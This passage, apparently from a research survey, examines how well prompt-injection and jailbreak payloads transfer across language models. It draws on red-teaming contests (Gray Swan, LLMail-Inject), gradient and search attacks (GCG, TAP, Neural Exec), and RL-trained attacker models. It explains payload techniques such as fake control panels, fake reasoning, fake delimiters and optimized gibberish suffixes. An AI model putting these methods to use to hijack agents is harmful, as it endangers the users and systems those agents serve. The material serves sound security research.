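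When an attack took several turns, the replay kept the earlier conversation, including the source model's replies, and the target produced only the final response. The target therefore continued a conversation in which the source model might already have partly complied.

Contestants also found loopholes in the scoring. In one scenario, the goal was to make the agent write in French, which its system prompt forbade, and a contestant passed the judge by asking for the word "week-end" a hundred times. Nothing in that request is likely to trigger a refusal, so such a loophole should transfer almost perfectly. The stricter judge probably removed some of these payloads, but Zou and colleagues do not say how many remained.

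### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, dropped direct attacks. Contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios and produced 8,648 successful attacks, according to results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. The agents called tools in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots in 8.

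Dziemian and colleagues replayed up to nine winning payloads for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran them on all 13 models in the contest and on two that had not been in it, Gemini 3 Pro and the non-thinking version of Kimi K2, which answers without a reasoning phase. Four models cannot process images, so the researchers left out the screenshot scenarios for them and ran the remaining 2,449 payloads. The table lists the targets for which the paper's text gives a rate.

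| Target model | In the contest | Payloads replayed | Of these, collected on this model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Yes | 2,679 | 276 | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Yes | 2,679 | 315 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 2,679 | 344 | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without thinking | No | 2,449 | 0 | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | 2,449 | 211 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 2,679 | 0 | 16% |
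| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 2,679 | 44 | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than the contest's own, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, because every payload in the pool had already succeeded against at least one model. They also depend on which models the payloads were taken from. The pool has 344 payloads from successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from attacks on Opus 4.5, so it consists mainly of payloads that worked on the weaker models.

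The 2.5% attack success rate on Opus 4.5 overstates transfer because it includes reruns of payloads that had already succeeded against Opus 4.5. The rate amounts to about 67 successes. At least half of the payloads collected on a Claude model worked on that model again, so between 22 and 44 of the 67 came from Opus 4.5's own set. The other 2,635 payloads, which had succeeded against some other model, therefore worked on Opus 4.5 only 0.9 to 1.7% of the time.

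The pool contains only successful payloads, so it provides no proper base rate to compare with that figure. The contest's success rate is a rough substitute. On Opus 4.5, contestants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, so a payload that had won elsewhere was perhaps two or three times as likely to work as an average attempt. The true gain is probably smaller, because the contest's success rate is lowered by half-finished drafts that nobody would have replayed.

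### Carrying payloads between anonymous models

The interface hid the models' identities by giving each contestant their own random set of names for the 13 models. Contestants therefore could not target a known weakness of GPT-5, for example, but they could still send the same payload to all 13.

For several models, successes began to accumulate faster after a few thousand attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that contestants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply when contestants discovered templates that worked on many models.

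Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate strings only within each model-scenario pair, so a payload that beat two models could enter the pool twice, once under each model. When the copy listed under one model is replayed on the other and succeeds, the success counts as a transfer in the matrix, even though the contestant had already made the payload work on both.

### The two models that no contestant attacked

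None of this can happen with a model that was absent from the contest, so Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 (without thinking) are the closest test of unseen models in the data.

About 16% of the payloads succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because the pool includes 344 payloads that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, the remaining 2,335 would have succeeded about 37% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most about 18% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model was at least twice as vulnerable to payloads developed against other models. Still, at a 16% success rate, an attacker who had never queried Gemini 3 Pro and tried ten unrelated payloads from this pool would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

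Kimi K2 without thinking is a weaker test of transfer, because the version with thinking was in the contest and supplied 211 of the payloads. The attack success rate was 35% without thinking and 30% with it, and Dziemian and colleagues infer that thinking may have made the model more robust. One pair of variants, with each payload run once, is weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) collected payloads that contestants had written into emails and replayed them, without further optimization, on models the contest had not used. The payloads succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injection. The two GPT-5 models received the emails as tool output, where instruction hierarchy training should have helped.

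The same paper reports attack success rates of at most 0.2% for GPT-5 on earlier agent benchmarks. As with the trained attackers in the previous section, a near-zero score on a static benchmark poorly predicted how well varied payloads would work. Here the payloads came from people who had never practised on the model.

The Arena replay changed only the model, so it tested payloads written by contestants who knew the conversation and the target action. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually knows neither the conversation nor the model, so the 16% success rate on Gemini 3 Pro is an optimistic estimate for that attacker.

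### Payloads from robust and from vulnerable models

Dziemian and colleagues also grouped the replayed payloads by source model, the model on which contestants had collected them. The ranges below show how success varied between these groups.

| Source of the payloads | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44 to 81% |
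| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1 to 5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 64% on more vulnerable models |

At least 95 of the payloads that had worked on Qwen3 VL failed on every closed model, and the organizers published those 95 because they posed little risk to anyone else. On Opus 4.5, about 18 of the successes came from payloads that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at least 22 came from payloads that had worked on Opus 4.5 itself. The 2,485 payloads from the other eleven models therefore produced at most about 27 successes on Opus 4.5, or 1.1%.

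The base-rate identity predicts much of this gap. Across the whole pool, 53% of payloads worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, so the transfer rate from Qwen3 VL to Opus 4.5 should be about a twentieth of the rate in the other direction. Since 44 to 81% of Opus 4.5's payloads worked on other models, about 2 to 4% of Qwen3 VL's 276 payloads, or six to ten, should have worked on Opus 4.5. Zero or close to zero did.

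The shortfall comes at least partly from grouping payloads by source model, which keeps the identity from holding exactly here. If a payload would work on both models but the contestant submitted it against Opus 4.5, it appears in the Opus 4.5 row and can't count as transfer from Qwen3 VL. The grouping therefore exaggerates the asymmetry. Regrouping the same replays by whether each payload succeeded in the replay itself would remove the problem.

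Comparisons on a third model also show that payloads taken from successful attacks on Opus 4.5 were more likely to work. On Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the pool worked, compared with at least 44% of the payloads from Opus 4.5. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1% of the payloads from Qwen3 VL worked, compared with at least 44% of those from Opus 4.5.

It is less clear why the payloads that beat Opus 4.5 transferred better. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, whereas they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Those 13 were presumably the easier scenarios, where any payload would have had a better chance. A fair test would compare the Opus 4.5 payloads with other payloads from the same scenarios.

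The group also has only 44 payloads, so a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because a few people wrote most of the material. The 50 most active of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of all activity.

The Agent Red Teaming challenge is older but gives better evidence on this question, because its sample was nearly balanced across scenarios. Payloads from some of its robust models still transferred best. HackAPrompt, also sampled across its challenges, found the reverse for ChatGPT and GPT-3. Overall, the contests suggest that payloads from robust models tend to transfer better. HackAPrompt is an exception, but its models had far less training against injection.

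The same tendency is the main transfer finding in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a commentary on the Arena by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis methods. It reports that payloads from more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, "but not the other way around". The third-model comparisons support the first half of that finding. Base rates alone would produce the second half, because payloads of any kind succeed less often on more robust models.

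CAISI adds that more capable models were not always more robust, and that contests become more useful as models grow robust to known static attacks. CAISI was involved in the competition, so its commentary is not an independent check. Developers were involved too. Anthropic, whose models were the most robust in the results, proposed the competition and advised on its design. Hiding the model names from contestants at least kept them from favouring or sparing any company's models.

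### Templates that work with small changes

Both Gray Swan contests also included a search for universal payloads, which work in many scenarios and on many models after minimal edits. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 768 numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They linked any two winning payloads whose cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction, was above 0.8. Payloads joined by a chain of links formed a cluster, and they kept clusters that covered at least three scenarios.

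Five clusters remained. The largest has 63 payloads, from 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. All 63 present the agent's situation as a simulation and include a fake control panel, so that the model treats the planted instructions as privileged. Their average similarity is 0.92, so they are small variations on one template rather than a chain of texts that drift apart. The next largest clusters are much narrower. One imitates a formal document that replaces the normal rules, and another uses lines and symbols to make its rules look urgent.

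The main cluster has a narrower reach than its size suggests. Its 21 scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, and its 63 payloads can cover at most a third of them. The clusters contain only winning payloads, so they do not show how often the same template failed. A single contestant wrote every payload in each of the four widest-ranging clusters, while nine contestants contributed to the fifth. The nine models in the main cluster may be only those on which one persistent person tried the template and won.

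Zou and colleagues report a previously missing figure for one template from the earlier contest, its success rate across all scenarios tested. The template works in a single turn and has a slot for any harmful request. It made the agent break its policy in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These are high rates for a fixed format, though all five models are now old and three belong to one family.

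### Which strategies carried over

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attempts, group the labels and reduce them to 27 strategies. Attempts used about four strategies on average. Fake reasoning written to look like the model's own thoughts had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Telling the model to stop thinking critically had a rate of 4.1%, and fake delimiters and promises or threats each had a rate of 4.0%. Emotional appeals had the lowest, at 1.6%.

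Most strategies had success rates between 3 and 4.3%, close to the overall rate of 3.2%. A payload's strategy is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will work, and contestants who sent many attempts in a single style could easily have moved a strategy up or down the ranking. The best strategies for tool-using agents also mostly differed from the best for coding agents.

The ranking of techniques changed in the replay. Payloads containing a ready-written tool call, fake delimiters or an invented exchange between user and assistant each succeeded about 30% of the time, while fake reasoning fell to 27%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that reasoning formats differ between models, so an imitation that works on one may fail on another. The gap is only three points, and most of the replayed payloads came from less robust models. Dziemian and colleagues also ran most of the contest's models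 with thinking disabled, and do not know whether fake reasoning would work as well on models that reason before answering.

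## Payloads optimized on open models and tried on closed ones

Contestants improve a payload by reading the model's replies and rewriting. An attacker who has a model's weights can automate this with a program that measures how close each candidate payload comes to success and makes small changes to it. Developers of closed models keep their weights private, so the attacker runs the search on an open model and hopes the resulting payload also works on closed ones.

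### Greedy coordinate gradient

Most of this work uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They designed it for jailbreaks. The attacker takes a request that the model would refuse and adds a block of filler, usually 20 tokens. The attacker also picks a target reply, typically an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help. A refusal gives a search program nothing to work with, because one refusal looks much like another. But a model assigns some probability to every possible reply, however unlikely, so the program can tell whether a change to the filler made agreement more likely. GCG measures this with a loss:

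L(x) = −log p(target reply | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the filler. The loss is about 13.8 if the model gives the target reply a probability of one in a million, and about 0.7 if the probability is one in two. The target covers only the start of the reply because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to comply.

The program then has to find filler tokens that lower the loss. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are several hundred thousand ways to change a single token, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist changes. It represents each token as a list of numbers, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and calculates how the loss would respond to a small move towards each alternative token. This only roughly estimates the effect of a real swap, which replaces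 the token entirely.

GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It runs the model on 512 of these, chosen at random, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. After about 500 rounds, the filler usually looks like gibberish.

To find a universal payload, the program adds up the losses over several requests, and if the attacker wishes, over several models:

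minimize over s: Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(xⱼ, s)

Here s is the shared filler, j runs over the requests and m over the models. Zou, Wang and colleagues got better results by adding the requests one at a time, each only after the filler worked on the earlier ones. The gradients can be summed over models only if the models share a tokenizer, because each model's gradient has one entry per token in its vocabulary.

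### The original claim, for jailbreaks

The idea that such strings transfer predates chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported triggers that worked across inputs and models, although all the models were trained on the same dataset. Zou, Wang and colleagues made the much stronger claim that gibberish found on small open models could jailbreak the commercial chatbots of the time.

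"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimized suffixes for 25 harmful requests on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. One run also used two Guanaco models. The paper then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests against models that had not been used in the optimization.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
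| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| GCG suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several GCG suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The gain over the baselines in the first two rows is large on every model except Claude 2, but some of the figures depend on more tries than a blind attacker may have. The Vicuna row shows the better of two suffixes on each target, and an attacker could identify the better one only by querying the target. The last row counts a success if any of the suffixes worked, so it is a form of ASR@k. For PaLM 2, Zou, Wang and colleagues sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied.

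They also suggested that the payloads transferred better to the GPT models than to Claude because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. That training may have made Vicuna resemble the GPT targets more than an arbitrary open model would.

Searching too long also hurts transfer. In the run on four models, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even as the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. The later swaps apparently fit quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco. An attacker would do better to stop early, but can't tell when from the loss on the source models.

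### Triggers that fail on other models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim more widely in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimized three suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open models. They reported how much a suffix raised the ASR over the bare request, rather than the raw ASR. They also replaced the earlier string-matching test of success, which they considered brittle, with a classifier that judges whether a reply is harmful.

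Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained these three with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, while Vicuna and Guanaco had learned only by imitating example answers. The test also favored the attack, because Meade and colleagues reused the 25 requests on which they had optimized the suffixes.

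Optimizing on the more robust models did not help. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and those optimized on 13B failed on 7B, but the suffixes often failed on their source models too. Suffixes optimized on 13B raised success on that same model by only 4 points on average, and two of the three optimized on both sizes together produced no harmful replies from either. A payload that fails on its source gives almost no evidence about transfer, so these runs mostly show that GCG struggles against preference-trained models even with full access.

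The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They don't deny that transferable suffixes exist, but argue that GCG cannot find them reliably because its results vary a lot from one run to the next. They also warn that OpenAI may have patched its models against such strings, or added filters around them, without disclosing it.

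None of this settles the question for prompt injection, where the attacker's request may trigger no refusal at all.

### Gibberish payloads against agents

Hofer and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer for injections. They kept the attacker's command in plain language and used GCG to choose 15 tokens before it and 15 after it. They optimized these tokens to make the agent reply with a sentence announcing that it will do what the attacker wants. Targeting the exact tool call worked less well in a small comparison (about 5% success against 13%), probably because a tool call is long and a single wrong character breaks it.

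An attacker plants text, which the victim's software converts back into tokens that may differ from the ones the attacker optimized. Hofer and colleagues therefore allowed only printable ASCII characters and rejected any token swap if the resulting sequence changed when converted to text and back. They ran this check with the source model's tokenizer, so it did not guard against another model's tokenizer splitting the same text differently.

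Their main experiment used 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, payloads optimized for one pair succeeded 23.0% of the time. Universal payloads, optimized on 18 pairs that partly overlapped with these 80, succeeded 24.1% of the time. For the transfer test, they chose 20 pairs on which GCG had worked at least some of the time and ran the payloads for those pairs unchanged on seven other models.

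| Model | Payloads for one task | Universal payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% on each | Below 2% on each |

Payloads from the 4-billion-parameter model still worked fairly often on a model in the same family almost sixty times its size. Universal payloads succeeded less often than single-task payloads on the source model but transferred better. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their original success rate, while single-task payloads kept two fifths. A payload that has to work across many tasks is less able to exploit the details of any one prompt, which may partly explain why it transfers better.

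Hofer and colleagues conclude that GCG payloads are largely specific to a model family, and that differences in architecture and training matter more than size. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that the three models with the lowest rates resist injection in general. These models come from developers who train against injection, and all three are hard to attack by any method. Even a search that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded only about 4.5% of the time. Testing the payloads on an open model from another family with little resistance to injection would have separated the two explanations. Hofer and colleagues used such a model, Gemma 3 4B, elsewhere in the study but did not include it among the targets.

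Gemini 2.5 Flash is the nearest substitute, and the results on it favour the family explanation. When Chen and colleagues ran the handwritten important-instructions template on that model, it succeeded in 23.6% of AgentDojo cases, three times the rate of the universal GCG payloads. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of cases. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly open to injection, and the gibberish optimized on Qwen3-4B was a poor way to exploit it.

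A plain command sometimes worked on Qwen3-4B without any optimization, so the rates within the Qwen family also need a baseline. Hofer and colleagues do not report how often plain commands worked on the larger Qwen models for the 20 selected pairs, so some of the 22 to 36% may come from the command itself and not from the tokens around it. The source rates may also be too high if they come from the same runs used to select the pairs.

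A rate below 2% means fewer than ten successes in the 480 runs on each model. The four random starts yielded only four universal payloads, and one that happened to transfer well could account for the whole 7.7% on Gemini.

### Random swaps work about as well

Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradient shortlist with random tokens. The program still ran the model on each candidate and kept the one with the lowest loss. On the workplace-chat and office tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Across four attempts, the random version succeeded at least once on about 67% of pairs and the gradient version on 50%. The researchers suggest that the loss is too irregular for the gradient, a local estimate, to help much.

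This weakens one supposed advantage of open weights, since the search needs the probability of the target reply but apparently not the gradient. It also lets an attacker combine models with different tokenizers. Gradients from such models can't be added directly, but their losses can, because each loss is a single number. An attacker could therefore add the losses of a Qwen model and a Gemma model and look for a string that lowers both.

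Hofer and colleagues didn't test payloads optimized on open models against closed ones, and they list their use of a single source model as a limitation. They point to RAILS, a gradient-free search for jailbreaks whose developers report transfer to closed models across different tokenizers. Whether injections that must produce a correct tool call would also transfer this way is an open question.

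### Search by an attacker model

In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the other method in the study, an attacker model writes payloads in whole sentences and a judge model scores the target's responses from 1 to 10. TAP keeps up to eight of the best candidates and has the attacker improve them, for up to five rounds. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 as the attacker and GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Time per search |
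|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | 1.5 hours |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 0.6 hours |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |

TAP relied on an unreliable judge. On Qwen3-4B, only 52% of the attempts that the judge scored as successes had changed the simulated records as the attacker wanted. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the payloads, sometimes refused to write one and occasionally warned the target that the payload was an attack. Presenting the task as a defensive security test cut the share of failed searches that ended in a refusal or an empty payload from about 47% to 23%.

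Hofer and colleagues never tested whether TAP's payloads transfer, and TAP's results on GPT-5 come from searches that queried GPT-5. Still, the payloads it found suggest that many optimized on Qwen3-4B may fail on GPT-5. On Qwen3-4B, a generic message posing as an administrator's override often succeeded at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored such messages. The payloads that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content with an action built in, such as a bill with the attacker's payment details or a notice that the user's task could not proceed until another step was complete.

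Because TAP stops once it finds a payload that works, a search on Qwen3-4B would usually end with an override message and never reach the kind of payload that GPT-5 acts on. If so, TAP payloads from a weak source model would transfer poorly to GPT-5 even though they are fluent English, and an attacker would need to search on a more resistant model. This agrees with the Agent Red Teaming results, where payloads from some of the harder models transferred best, but no one has tested it with TAP.

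Hofer and colleagues left the travel application out of the universal search. TAP's payloads lost little effectiveness when moved to that application on Qwen3-4B, but they never succeeded there on GPT-5, the stronger model.

### Three attacks with wider claims

*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), uses "universal" for payloads meant to work across users' instructions and data, rather than across models. They tested the payloads only on Llama 2 7B, the model they had optimized them on. To steady the search, they added momentum to GCG, so that each step combines the current gradient with earlier ones.

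The search used only five training examples to produce 150-token payloads that worked across seven language tasks. They made the model give a fixed malicious reply 81% of the time. When the reply also had to address the user's request, success fell to about 35%. Handwritten attacks scored zero throughout. This is good evidence that one string can work whatever the user asks, which matters to an attacker who plants text without knowing who will encounter it. However, Liu and colleagues offer no evidence about whether the payloads work on models that weren't used in the search.

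Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) examined transfer in *Neural Exec*. They used a GCG-like search to find a wrapper, a few tokens placed before and after any command the attacker chooses. The search aims to make the model respond to the wrapped command, buried in a document, as it would if a user had typed the command alone, rather than to produce a fixed target reply. They average over many documents and thousands of commands to keep the wrapper from depending on any one of them. On the models used for the search, the wrappers beat the best of 12 handwritten ones by 200 to 500%, and reached about 95% success on Llama 3 8B.

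By default, the wrappers transferred only to a limited extent. The exception was a wrapper optimized on OpenChat 3.5, starting from a handwritten wrapper instead of random tokens. It outperformed the handwritten baselines by 170% on the other open models. A handwritten starting point may keep the search near wording that many models respond to. But OpenChat 3.5 is built on a Mistral model, and two of the other three open models in the main evaluation came from Mistral, so part of the gain may be transfer within a model family. Pasquini and colleagues also found that the search drifted towards fragments resembling chat-template markers and code comments, which many models were trained on.

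Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the largest claim, in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*. They took successful payloads from an online game in which players attacked and defended chatbots, split them into parts, and recombined the parts into thousands of templates. They ran 20,000 template-and-task combinations on Qwen2.5 7B, recorded the model's internal activations, and trained a small classifier on them to predict which attempts would succeed. From the classifier they derived an energy score E, which is meant to be lower for stronger payloads.

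The search then edits a payload one token at a time. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, proposes a replacement that suits the context, and the program accepts the change from X to X′ with probability

min(1, [e^(−E(X′)) · p(old token)] / [e^(−E(X)) · p(new token)])

where p is BERT's probability for the token given its neighbours. Edits that lower the energy usually pass, and some that raise it also pass, which helps the search escape dead ends. The result stays readable. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 128 for these payloads, 99 for handwritten ones and over 17,000 for GCG's, so a simple filter for strange text would catch only the last group.

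The program never queries the target models, all of which are from 2024. According to the paper's text, GCG falls from 58.6% on the source to 5.55% on Llama 3.1, while the new method falls only from 71.6% to 44.4%. In the paper's results table, however, 5.55% and 44.4% are the figures for Llama 3. Those for Llama 3.1 are 6.66% and 44.0%, so the conclusion hardly changes. The table's row for the starting payloads, before any optimization, does change the conclusion.

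| Payloads | Qwen2.5 7B (source) | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean of the four unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.7% | 20.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Starting payloads | 58.0% | 60.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 23.2% | 41.3% |
| After optimization | 71.6% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 44.1% |

Optimization added about 14 points on the source model and less than 3 on average on the other models, with no gain on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o-mini. Human-written text already accounted for almost all the transfer in the headline comparison, so the experiment mostly shows that recombined human payloads transfer much better than GCG's gibberish. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the source, the optimized payloads did worse on Llama 3.1 itself (36.8%) than the starting payloads in the table.

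The method looks better on new tasks. On two tasks the classifier had not seen, the starting payloads succeeded 20.7% of the time across the five models and the optimized payloads 36.6%, with a gain on every model. But two tasks are few, and results in this study vary widely by task. For example, a separate set of expert-written payloads scored zero on GPT-4o-mini in the five main tasks and 31.7% in the two new ones.

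*Claudini* (2026) studies the automated discovery of new attack algorithms. An algorithm that works on many models is useful to an attacker who can run it separately on each one, but its success would not show that a string found on one model works on another. An attacker needs strings that transfer this way when the target's weights are private.

### Which models were unseen, and how old they are

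| Study | Source models | Unseen targets | Targets released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou, Wang and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Several open models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and 2, PaLM 2 | 2023 or earlier |
| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco, Llama 2, Gemma, Starling | Other models among 13 open ones, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 2023 to 2024 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | None | Not applicable |
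| Pasquini and colleagues | OpenChat 3.5, for the wrapper that transferred | Other open models | 2023 to 2024 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini | 2024 |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three larger Qwen3 models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 |

Transferred GCG strings succeeded against OpenAI's models 29 to 47% of the time with a single suffix in 2023, but 0.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and less than 2% on GPT-5. The attacks changed from jailbreaks to direct injection and then to agent hijacking, so the drop doesn't reliably measure improvements in training. A filter in front of a closed model would also lower the success rate, because GCG strings are easy to recognize as abnormal.

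The source models cover a narrower range than the target models. Every source model used for injection in the table has about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none was specially trained by its developers to resist injected instructions. The near-zero rates on closed models therefore apply only to gibberish from small, easily hijacked models. They don't show what an attacker could find by searching on a large open model that resists injection about as well as the closed ones do.

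## Payloads and attacker models trained against substitute models

TAP searches for a payload for one case and leaves the attacker model unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model, rewarding it for payloads that work on the models it trains against, so that it writes better payloads for new cases and possibly for new targets.

### Learning from successes and failures

At each training step, the attacker model gets a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and writes a group of payloads for it. The training software plants each payload in a tool result, runs the target model, and checks whether it took the intended action with the correct arguments. The reward is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

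Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each payload with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the payload's reward, r̄ the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes the attacker model more likely to write text like the payloads with a positive advantage Aᵢ and less likely to write text like the others, and limits how much each update can change the model. If one payload in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. The method needs only the outcome of each attempt, so it also works on closed models.

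If all eight payloads fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the attacker model learns nothing about what works. The same happens if all eight succeed. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues write the chance that a group of K payloads contains both a success and a failure as

Λ = average over cases of [1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ]

where s is the chance that a single payload succeeds on that case. The term (1 − s)ᴷ is the chance that all K fail, and sᴷ the chance that all succeed. For groups of eight and the same s on every case, the formula gives:

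| Chance that one payload succeeds | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |

When the success rate s is small, the chance that a group of K payloads includes a success is about K × s. At a 0.1% success rate, the software must test about 1,000 payloads for each group the attacker model can learn from. Larger groups don't solve this, because finding one success still takes about 1/s attempts. Yin and colleagues use the term "cold-start problem" for the extreme case, in which the untrained attacker model never succeeds.

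### Training on an easy model and a hard one together

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the open model Llama-3.1-8B as an attacker. With plain GRPO, the attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against an ordinary copy of the same model, but almost never against models that resist injection. Training first against a weak model and then against GPT-4o didn't help, because the attacker still earned almost no reward against GPT-4o.

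RL-Hammer, a method by Wen and colleagues, runs every payload on an easy model and a robust model at the same time. A payload earns 1 if it succeeds on both, α if it succeeds only on the robust model, and 1 − α if it succeeds only on the easy one, where α is between 0 and 1. Payloads in a group can therefore earn different rewards even if they all fail on the robust model. Wen and colleagues had noticed that an attacker model training on an easy target sometimes found payloads midway through training that also worked on a robust one, but then overfitted to the easy target. Joint training lets the attacker keep such payloads. Wen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for writing differently from the original model.

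The attacker models were trained on 310 attacker goals from InjecAgent and tested on 100 others. Every attacker model in the table was also trained against Llama-3.1-8B as an easy target. The figures are success rates in percent, and parentheses mark results on a model used in training.

| Attacker trained on | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
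|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | (98) | 7 | 1 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59 | 5 | (92) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 80 | 63 | (29) | (72) | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 63 | 5 | 0 | (92) | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | (83) | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 8 | (77) |

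Some of the transfer is substantial, since the handwritten baselines never exceeded 5% on any of these seven models. Transfer was not consistently better between models from the same developer. Attackers trained on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash transferred well to each other's targets, at 56% and 63%, while the attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded on GPT-5. No attacker trained only on other models scored above 1% on GPT-5.

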